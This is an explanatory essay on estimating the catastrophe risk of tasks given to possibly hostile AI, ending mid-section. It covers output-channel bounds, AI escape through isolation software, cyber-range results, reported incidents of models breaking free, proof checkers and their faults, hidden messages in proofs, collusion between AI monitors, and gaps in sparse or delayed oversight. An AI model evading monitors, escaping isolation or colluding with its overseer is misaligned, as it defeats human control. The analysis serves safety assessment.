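Past experience alone isn't enough to support the invented score of 1 in 100,000. If laboratories had run a million comparable experiments without a catastrophe, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that the average risk was below about 3 in a million. Multiplying by 16 gives a bound of about 1 in 21,000, nearly five times the invented score. They would need almost 5 million uneventful experiments to support that score from the record alone. Experiments on the safety of advanced AI have no such record, partly because the harm from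 a misleading result might not appear until somebody relies on it.

The estimate can also be much higher than one in a billion. For example, if each design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous later AI look safe, and that mistake would end in catastrophe 1 time in 100, then *e* is 1 in 100,000 and the bound for 16 designs is 1 in 6,250. The AI still has only 4 bits, but getting this decision wrong is dangerous. Choosing among 16 colours for a website would also involve 4 bits, but *e* would be far smaller.

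Few people have the experience to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. If *e* is 1,000 times higher, keeping the same bound requires about 10 fewer bits. With *e* at one in a million, 10 bits give a bound of about 1 in 1,000, and 20 bits give no bound. But an error in *e* changes the bound only in proportion, so if the true *e* is ten times the estimate, the correct bound is ten times higher, however capable the AI is. Failed attacks by a red team weaker than the AI don't limit the error in a score this way.

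The people who read the output affect *e* too. They might check a design carefully if it was drawn at random, but relax if it came from an AI that has been right 50 times before. The same design would then be more dangerous when the AI recommends it, and assessors who estimated the risk for a random draw would have a number that is too low. Researchers could commit to the same checks in both cases. They could also have a colleague mix the AI's choices with random ones, so that the team running the experiment doesn't know which is which.

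Keeping the output small may be harder. A researcher who receives only "7" as the AI's choice among 16 designs will want to know why. If the company lets the AI add a paragraph of explanation, the bound no longer applies, even though the official task hasn't changed. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the company will keep the restriction after months of good advice and under pressure to move faster.

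### The proof that containment is undecidable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that containing a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle. Their argument seems to rule out any valid score for such a system. It builds on the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program and every input.

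No checker can always tell whether a program would harm people. If one existed, then for any program *T*, we could write a new program that runs *T* in isolation and does something harmful once *T* has finished. The new program would harm people only if *T* stops, so running the checker on it would reveal whether *T* stops. No method can do this for every program.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI can run any program a computer can run, and that at least one of its available operations harms humans. They define containment as a strategy that blocks the AI when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to predict harm correctly in every case, which the proof rules out.

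The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single method that works for all programs. People can often settle particular cases. For example, a program that only prints "7" will clearly stop. The paper also discusses "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them for every size, but mathematicians know exactly which programs they are for the smallest sizes.

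The bit-counting bound doesn't require a prediction of what the AI will do either. The assessor assumes that the AI will choose the worst output available and estimates how bad that could be. An assessor can also refuse a task that might have been safe, whereas containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it must allow every harmless action. They say that the mathematics limits our ability to guarantee "a null catastrophic risk", but a score of 1 in 100,000 isn't a guarantee of zero risk.

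Engineers can formally verify restricted kinds of program, and do so for safety-critical uses such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues consider these narrower cases but doubt that this approach can help with superintelligence, because people would want such a system to take in the state of the world and work on epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a serious doubt about how useful restricted systems would be, but it doesn't make the bound false. An AI that picks one of 16 designs can take in any amount of information about the world, since the bound restricts only its output.

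### When the isolation itself can fail

The bound also assumes that the assessors have counted every channel through which the AI can affect the outside world. If the AI can refuse to answer, it has 17 possible outputs instead of 16. If people can notice when it answers, the timing also carries information, unless the system releases every answer at a fixed time. The computer that runs the AI leaves a much larger gap in the count. It is usually connected to a network, and the claim that "the AI can send out only one number" usually means that software is supposed to block everything else.

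Let *f* be the chance that the AI gets past that software if it tries, and *g* the chance that a catastrophe follows if it does. The bound becomes

2^*b* × *e* + *f* × *g*.

With 16 outputs and *e* at one in a billion, the first part is 1 in 62.5 million. If *f* is 1 in 1,000 and *g* is 1 in 10, the second part is 1 in 10,000, which is more than 6,000 times larger. Shortening the menu would hardly change the total. And *f* depends on how good the AI is at breaking through security, so the capability gap matters again.

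*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported some of the strongest evidence so far about this kind of ability. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI tries to compromise without human help. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute deliberately built a weak route for attackers into its earlier ranges, but not into this one. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. A security firm helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

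OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
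| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives 95 per cent confidence that its success rate under these conditions is at least 78 per cent. The institute also saw both Astra models do original security research, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It judges that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models' cyber abilities. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

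Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test does not show whether the models could have avoided detection. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. But the models had no login details and no internet access. The range was smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since passing the test does not show the most a model can do.

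A worst-case assessor would ignore the first of these caveats, because a hostile AI would not hold itself back. The absence of defenders matters more, because a laboratory that watches its network around the clock could catch attacks that went unopposed in the test. The models were also breaking into systems inside a network, which is different from escaping a computer that a developer has sealed off. So the result doesn't provide a value for *f* at any particular company.

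It does show how fast *f* can go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, and a company that used it that summer to test defences like Zero Energy's would have seen every attack fail. By mid-November a newer model from the same developer was getting through every time. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so even in July its failures were not firm evidence that it couldn't break through. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range to hold for much longer. If specialists misjudged defences they had built themselves, an assessor should hesitate to write "1 in 1,000" for *f* just because nobody has broken through yet.

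The set-up error is a different kind of warning, because a score depends on an accurate list of the AI's affordances, and here experts in testing dangerous abilities gave two models more access than they meant to. Other tests in 2026 had more serious consequences. In July, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that AI that OpenAI had trained to look for security weaknesses escaped human control and hacked another company. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means. In some of these cases, such as the Claude Mythos 5 test, the AI didn't break through any barrier. But the cases suggest that a real system can have more open channels than its assessors have counted,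 and that an AI doesn't have to be strongly superhuman to use them.

Developers can make *f* depend less on software. They could run the AI on a computer with no network connection and give it four lamps, which can show 16 patterns. A person would read the pattern and write down the number it stands for. To send anything else, the AI would need a physical effect that the builders had overlooked or help from someone with access to the machine. Carlsmith's scepticism about confining a superintelligent AI still applies to both routes, but the confinement would not depend on millions of lines of code being free of flaws.

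An AI whose only output is four lamps can do few jobs. It can choose among experiment designs, but it can't write server code, because the code is thousands of bits long and has to run on live machines.

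## The view that checkable outputs keep scores valid

Although a proof can run to millions of lines, the theorem task got the lowest of the three invented scores because people use the theorem only if the checking program accepts the proof. On this view, assessors can study the checker instead of the AI.

For this to work, the checker has to be sound, meaning that it almost never accepts a false claim, even from a party with unlimited computing power and time. Some very simple tests have this property.

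### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. If each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the ordinary method needs a thousand billion multiplications. Suppose researchers give this job to an AI they don't trust. It receives the tables *A* and *B* and returns a table *C*, supposedly their product. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to check *C* without repeating the work:

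1. Once the AI has handed over *C*, the checker flips a coin 10,000 times to make a random list of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies *B* by the list, and then *A* by the result.
3. It multiplies *C* by the same list.
4. If the two answers differ, *C* is wrong. If they match, the checker tries again with a new list.

Multiplying a table by a list takes only 100 million multiplications at this size, so each trial takes about 300 million.

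A correct *C* passes every trial. An incorrect one passes each trial with probability at most one half, as a small example shows. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose the AI instead returns (4, 4) and (10, 9). The four possible lists are equally likely.

| Random list | *A* × (*B* × list) | *C* × list | Result |
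|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | fails |

The same reasoning works for any size of table and any error. If *C* is false, at least one of its numbers is wrong. The coin flip for that number's column decides whether the number counts in the trial. Changing this flip changes the gap between the two answers by the size of the error, so the answers can't match for both heads and tails. A false *C* therefore fails at least half the time, whatever the other flips were.

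After 20 trials, the chance of a false product passing all of them is at most one half to the power 20, or about one in a million. This limit doesn't depend on the AI's ability, because however the AI places its errors, a false product has at most a one-half chance of passing each trial. A red team would need millions of failed attacks to support such a figure, whereas this check needs only 20 lists of coin flips and less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that the AI did.

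The guarantee holds only if the AI cannot predict the coin flips, because an AI that knew the lists in advance could arrange its errors so that every trial missed them. The guarantee also weakens with repeated attempts. An AI that could submit a million false products would have about a 61 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Researchers can prevent this by stopping at the first rejection, or by running 40 trials, which lowers the chance of accepting each false product to about one in a trillion.

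### Questioning a stronger party

Freivalds' check needs only one message from the AI. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks a prover with unlimited computing power a series of questions, which lets the verifier check some claims it otherwise couldn't.

Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks if she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time, but if the balls are identical, the friend can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers can convince her that the colours differ even though she can't see the difference.

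In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several other computer scientists, proved that this method covers every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. One such problem is deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex on a very large board. The verifier needs only coin flips and a modest amount of computing.

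All these claims have an exact mathematical form, but "This experiment design will not mislead us" does not, so the verifier would have nothing to calculate. Designing experiments is one of many tasks whose outputs are hard to check.

### Debate between two provers

Debate is a version of the interactive proof with two provers, meant partly for less exact claims. Two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. In the recursive form, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check directly. If each claim has ten parts and the debate goes ten levels deep, there are ten billion smallest claims, but the judge checks only one.

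Debate works if the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. A dishonest debater may split the argument into so many parts that neither side can tell where the flaw is. The honest debater then has good reason to think the conclusion is false but can't point to the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it appeared in early debate experiments without anyone planning it.

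*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) changes the second debater's task. The prover, Alice, breaks the claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and neither debater knows which steps are wrong. Bob can assign each step a 99 per cent probability of being correct. The chance that all 100 steps are correct is then only about 37 per cent, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Alice can object only by showing that a particular step should have a different probability, and she doesn't know enough to do that.

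An honest Alice can run into trouble for the same reason. If each of her 100 steps is really 99.9 per cent certain, her conclusion has about a 90 per cent chance of being right. But if Bob claims that each step is only 99 per cent certain, the total falls to 37 per cent, and each error is so small that Alice may struggle to expose it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that arguments are "stable", roughly meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion much. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover's false argument even without this assumption. They need it only to make the method useful, so that an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as a dishonest one.

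That safety guarantee needs an honest estimator, but an assessor whose worst-case score assumes that the AI wants a catastrophe can't also assume that a second copy of it will argue honestly. The two copies could agree to let a false claim through. Debate theory deals with this by rewarding each side for defeating the other, but an AI that wants a catastrophe more than the reward might not compete. Freivalds' check needs no honest party except the checker. Debate can support a worst-case score in the same way only if developers trust at least one debater or have another reason to believe the two won't cooperate.

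### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

A formal proof breaks a mathematical argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one against the rules of logic. A core program called the kernel does the checking. It doesn't use randomness, so a kernel without faults never accepts an invalid step.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly AI has changed the scale of formal proof. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It took 11 days and had 13 million lines. Nobody is likely to read a proof that long, but a kernel can check it.

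Mathematicians already accepted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof of it could not surprise them. Four days later OpenAI published a new result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The result was a proof that a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and OpenAI released a Lean version with the announcement. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, also in Lean. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), mathematicians who rushed to test the proof used a checking program that Breitner had just created.

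A larger release shows the difference between checked and unchecked work. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did.

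This fits the view that checking catches errors, but it is weak evidence on its own. About 55 per cent of the manuscripts had no Lean code, and a single mistake invalidated all three. Even if that mistake had been equally likely to occur in any manuscript, it would have had a better than even chance of occurring in an unchecked one. The better reason to trust the checked results is that a sound kernel rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, including a proof that depends on a sign error.

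### Proofs about software

Software engineers use the same method to prove that programs behave as they should. It used to take experts years, so it was impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The project, done with the company Theorem, took a few weeks.

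The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many varied inputs and check for crashes. Like a red team, which can try only some attacks, a fuzz test can try only some inputs. Claude instead had to prove that no input of the permitted size would cause a crash, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof system, checked the proof. The number of possible inputs below 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

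EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) shows how narrow each guarantee is. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library. For each entry point, the proved property is roughly that a test program will exit on every input under 64 megabytes without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code). This guarantee is for a program compiled for a RISC-V chip and run as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux.

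The property doesn't cover larger inputs, other entry points or multithreaded programs. It also doesn't guarantee that the library gives the right answers. A payment library that sent all the money to the wrong account could have this property, as long as it exited normally afterwards. For the server-code task, such a proof would rule out one family of flaws, but a hostile AI could still use others.

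Within the stated conditions, though, the proof applies to every input, including those that only a strongly superhuman attacker would think of.

### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether the statement is the one they wanted. Xena gives the example of two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement as written is false.

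A mistake that makes the statement false is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that makes it too easy to prove is dangerous. Suppose researchers want a proof that a program is safe on every input of up to 64 megabytes, but they mistakenly write a condition that no input can meet. The statement "every input that meets the condition is safe" is then true of any program, even a dangerous one, and an AI could prove it in a few lines without cheating.

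Some statements take far more than two lines. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of an area of algebra. The statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the "sporadic" groups, a small family of exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right, according to the post, is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

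A successful proof is good evidence that the definitions are right if the AI makes only honest mistakes, because a random mistake in the definitions would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. It is much weaker evidence under the worst-case assumption, because a hostile AI that wrote both the definitions and the proof could choose definitions that make a false version of the theorem provable. The statement and everything it depends on should therefore come from people, or at least from a source the AI under assessment can't influence.

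People can also assume that "checked" covers more than it does. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Xena calls this an impressive achievement in itself, but a reader who saw the code next to the paper could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

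In mathematics, experts can usually compare a formal statement with the ordinary one. This comparison is harder for software, because nobody may have written down what the program is supposed to do. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* points out that the expectations for existing software are scattered across email chains, bug reports and tweets. A company that wants to verify its server code would first have to turn these into exact statements, and could leave one out. Even CompCert, a formally verified compiler, had a bug in a verified part because the specification was incomplete.

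Supporters of verification accept that this difficulty remains. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that once AI can write the proofs, the hard part of verification will be writing the specification. People can then focus on a few pages of statements instead of millions of lines of proof. They can test a statement by asking for proofs of things that should follow from it, or by trying to prove that a program with a known flaw meets it. If the flawed program can be proved to meet the statement, the statement is too weak.

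### Faults in the checker

By summer 2026, a wrong proof had passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker, as *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes. Kleppmann had therefore been too confident in late 2025 when he called it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. His reason was that the checker is a small program that people have verified.

Running several checkers helps only if they don't share a fault. Paulson, who has worked on proof systems for decades, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the original kernel accepted. Known kernel faults had been rare, so this doesn't prove that independent checkers are useless. But assessors can't simply multiply the checkers' failure rates, because the checkers, like other safeguards, may share a fault.

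Lean's developers have since applied proof to the checkers themselves. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced four additional kernels, or proof checkers, for Lean. One of them, con-leche, is the checker that mathematicians used on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote it under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. Roughly, everything it accepts holds in a mathematical structure built from ordinary set theory, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker's own code.

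An AI therefore wrote the proof about the checker, and Lean's original kernel checked that proof. This is somewhat circular, but a false proof of consistency would get through only if the original kernel had a fault that the proof used. That is unlikely if the AI was honest, but a worst-case assessor has to consider that it might have exploited such a fault deliberately. Also checking the proof with kernels of different designs makes this harder to do.

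The remaining faults would most likely be in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language and to help prove that the translation follows the same checking method. A false proof would then have to exploit faults in two unrelated sets of tools at once. De Moura calls this "a high level of protection" against such bugs, but not complete protection.

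Long proofs may weaken the protection in practice. The Xena post describes an attempt to check the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory. The check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and says that the current way of running outside checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects. If AI writes longer proofs faster than checkers improve, people will be tempted to run only the quickest check.

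No AI tried to cheat on its own initiative in any of the known incidents. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit faults in Lean unless asked to. This is reassuring about today's systems, but it doesn't lower a worst-case score.

The capability gap still matters less here than it does for a red team. If no false proof can get past the checkers, even an unlimited AI can't find one. An assessor can therefore estimate how likely it is that a fault exists, which doesn't depend on the AI's ability, instead of how likely the AI is to find one. Stronger AI can even help by finding faults that developers can fix before a hostile AI uses them.

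### Correct proofs that do harm

A correct proof can still contain something that nobody asked for. A theorem has many valid proofs, and a long proof leaves the AI free to choose names, the order of steps and which earlier results to use. These choices could carry a message to a human reader or another AI system, and the checker would not detect it because it tests only whether the proof is valid.

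*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a similar problem for debate. Even when a debater follows the rules and argues honestly, the transcript can disclose true but dangerous information, because soundness only protects the judge against false conclusions.

Developers can remove most of this freedom by keeping the proof away from people and other systems. The checker reads the file and returns a single bit, "proved" or "not proved". Researchers then lose the ideas in the proof, which matters little if they only want to know whether some software has a certain flaw, but matters a lot if they hoped to learn new mathematics.

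Checking the file could also expose the computer to an attack. The Xena post describes putting Anthropic's code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all the computer's files. Lean's new checking command also uses a sandbox. A hostile AI might still try to attack the checking computer instead of fooling the kernel. Its chance of success would depend on its hacking ability, as it would if it attacked the software that isolates it.

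Even a single bit reporting whether a statement was proved can be dangerous. If the statement is that a widely used encryption method has a fast attack, the result "proved" would alarm banks that rely on the method, and attackers would learn that the attack is worth looking for. Researchers can avoid most such cases by choosing the statements themselves and leaving out any whose truth would be dangerous to reveal.

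### The score for the theorem task

These difficulties fit into one calculation. Let *w* be the chance that the formal statement differs from the intended one in a way that matters, and *k* the chance that some false proof can pass every checker in use. Let *h* be the chance of a catastrophe if people rely on a result that is false or isn't what they think it is. The remaining risk, from unwanted content, dangerous truths and attacks on the checking computer, is *u*. Then

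risk ≤ (*w* + *k*) × *h* + *u*.

Suppose *w* and *k* are both 1 in 1,000, and the theorem concerns prime numbers and has no practical use. Then *h* might be 1 in 100,000, and the first part of the risk is 1 in 50 million. The total risk is then well below the invented score of 1 in 1,000,000, provided *u* is also small.

Now suppose the theorem is that the software isolating an AI from the network is free of a certain flaw. People will give the AI more dangerous work because of the theorem, so *h* might be 1 in 10. With the same *w* and *k*, the first part rises to 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times the invented score. It would fall back to 1 in 1,000,000 only if the product of *w* and *k* were no more than 1 in 100,000. After the faults of 2026, few assessors could defend such a low figure for the checkers alone.

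The same kind of task can deserve very different scores, depending on how people use the result. Mistakes do the most harm in the proofs that would help most to make later tasks safe. If the company would have given the AI the dangerous work anyway, a proof that is wrong 1 time in 500 is still much better than no proof. But the score for the proof task has to include the risk from the later decision that depends on it.

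The figures for *w*, *k* and *h* are judgements about statements, programs and human decisions. As long as the AI didn't write the statement, none of them rises simply because a stronger AI writes the proof. Only *u* still depends on the AI's ability, mainly because the AI could attack the checking computer.

### Extending proofs to the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes using this approach for AI systems that act in the physical world. It describes three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or that its chance of failing is below some limit.

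For a robot arm in a factory, the specification might be that the arm never hits a person with more than a certain force. The world model would describe the motors, the sensors and how people move. If the verifier accepts the proof, the arm stays within the limit in every situation the model covers, whichever AI controls it.

The usual objection is that nobody can prove that the world model is accurate. If the model assumes that people move at no more than two metres per second and somebody trips and falls faster than that, the proof no longer applies. Engineers test their models against reality, but a test shows only that they match in the cases tried. A hostile AI would look for a case where they don't. Carlsmith's example of a test environment built from the wrong material illustrates the same problem, because people can't model an effect they don't know exists.

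Engineers can make the model's assumptions more conservative. For example, they could allow for people who move at ten metres per second, and add a separate device that cuts the power whenever a sensor reading falls outside the model's assumptions. But an arm that has to be safe around people moving that fast may have to work very slowly. The approach looks most promising for machines with few ways to act and physics that engineers understand well. Verified software is a favourable case because people designed the chip to follow exact rules, but even there the proofs for the 123 libraries rely on a model of Linux rather than Linux itself. A proof that a new drug is safe would need a more accurate model of the human body than anyone has.

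## The view that weaker trusted systems can watch a stronger AI

A proof checker needs an exact statement to check, and nobody can write one that covers everything people mean by "this change to the server code is harmless". A reviewer can still read the change and look for signs of harm. On this view, the reviewer can be less capable than the AI that wrote the code, as long as the reviewer is honest and good enough at noticing those signs.

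Carlsmith sees an advantage in watching for attacks instead of trying to foresee them all, because noticing harm is often easier than devising it. A football referee, for example, can spot a foul by a player who is far faster and more skilful.

Trusted AI systems can also read far more than people can, because AI labour is generally cheaper and faster. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI says it already uses across its standard internal deployments. The system uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to examine the coding agents' tool use and written reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people.

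The overseers can improve too. If people can vouch for one generation of AI, that generation can help them check a slightly stronger one, which can then help with the next. The gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it checks stays small at each step, even if the last AI is far more capable than any human.

### Trusted and untrusted overseers

An overseer of a superintelligent AI would need better-than-human help, as a red team would. Carlsmith thinks this help could come from many weaker or more specialised systems working together.

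That plan depends on whether the helpers are trusted, meaning that developers can assume they aren't working against the safety effort. Carlsmith gives humans and very weak AI systems such as GPT-4 as examples of trusted labour. The standard example of untrusted labour is a second copy of the AI being overseen.

Developers can trust a system like GPT-4 largely because it is weak. A more capable monitor would notice more, but developers would find it harder to justify calling it trusted. GPT-5.4 Thinking is much more capable than GPT-4, so an assessor who relied on it would need some other reason to trust it. Developers already get some protection from occasional human review of weaker AI systems. Occasional use of a trusted superhuman system could later provide similar protection, even if that system were slow and expensive.

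An untrusted overseer might approve harmful acts because it has the same aims as the AI it watches. Developers can make such collusion harder, for instance by limiting communication between the two and planting examples of bad behaviour to see whether the overseer reports them. Carlsmith expects these precautions to have some value, especially with weaker systems. With superintelligent systems, developers would have to anticipate ways of colluding that no human could think of, which is the problem they wanted the overseer to solve.

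Collusion also affects how an assessor computes a worst-case score. If the assessor assumes that both the AI and its monitor want a catastrophe, the monitor adds no protection. If the assessor assumes that the monitor is honest, the score depends on a judgement about the motives of the monitor, which is also an AI. The cautious option is to estimate the probability that the monitor is dishonest.

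### Oversight that is too scarce or too slow

Suppose an AI needs five harmful acts to escape from a company's network, and the company checks one act in 1,000 at random. Each act has a 99.9 per cent chance of going unchecked, so Carlsmith calculates a 99.5 per cent chance (0.999 to the power 5) that all five go unchecked. The checker's skill makes little difference, because the checker almost never sees a harmful act.

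The company has to check a large share of the acts before the picture changes.

| Share of acts checked | Chance that all five go unseen |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% |
| 1 in 2 | 3% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.001% |

Harm that takes many acts is easier to catch. If the AI needed 1,000 harmful acts, checking a random one in 1,000 of its acts would reveal at least one harmful act about 63 per cent of the time.

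If a monitor read everything but failed to recognise one harmful act in ten, it would also miss all five acts only 0.001 per cent of the time, provided its mistakes were independent. But as with separate safeguards, the same weakness could cause it to miss all five.

A monitor can also find the harm too late. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an automatic system quickly flags a problem, but a person has to confirm it and nobody is available until the next morning. OpenAI's internal monitor reviews sessions after they end, according to Tarre, so it can reveal a pattern of bad behaviour but can't stop a harmful act within the session. A company can hold back each change to server code until a monitor has read it, but there is no such pause when an agent acts on live systems minute by minute.

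Even a timely warning helps only if people can safely act on it. Carlsmith gives the extreme example of an AI running operations in a war, where switching it off might let the enemy invade. If the warning is about new server code, the company can usually keep the old version running, unless the new code was meant to fix an urgent fault.

Carlsmith considers scarcity and delay less fundamental problems than strategies that no overseer would recognise. Once trusted AI does the checking, a company can mostly solve scarcity and delay with more computing power. Companies may not pay for it, however, because checking every output thoroughly could put them at a disadvantage against competitors.

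How much of a task the monitor reviews at once also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, so the company paused access. Before restoring some access, it added monitoring of whole trajectories, the full sequence of steps in a task.

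### What the monitor can see

Some harms don't show up in a single record, however clever the reader. Suppose an online assistant tells a customer, "Your delivery address is 14 Mill Lane." If the address belongs to someone else, the assistant has leaked private data, but the sentence looks the same as it would if the address were the customer's own.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, turns this into a formula. Let *D* measure how different harmful and harmless records look, from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if they never look alike. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often it blocks harmful records and how often it approves harmless ones. For a monitor that reads one record at a time,

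balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + *D*/2.

When *D* is 0, no monitor, even a superintelligent one, can do better than chance without more information. To get it, the monitor could, for example, rerun the request with the other customer's data changed and see whether the answer changes.

Xu then tested nine AI models as monitors, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group given as an address. A 20-line program caught all of these, but the AI monitors averaged 60.9 per cent. In a related test, telling them what to check raised their average from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent. They reached 90 per cent when Xu gave them a real second run and a rule for comparing it with the first, but stayed at chance when asked to imagine the second run.

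The more capable models didn't do noticeably better, although a test of nine models could only reveal a large effect. A weaker monitor with the right information and instructions beat stronger ones without them, which partly supports using weaker monitors. But nothing in this test was trying to deceive the monitors, and Xu already knew what the monitors should look for. With a strongly superhuman AI, the people writing the instructions might not know which harm to include.

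Monitoring can also fail for lack of data. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) points out that companies using another firm's AI may lack the logs and records of tool use that even a good monitor needs.

### Four games between overseer and overseen

An assessor who relies on weaker systems to watch a stronger one needs to know how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this by having AI models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another AI from getting away with misbehavior.

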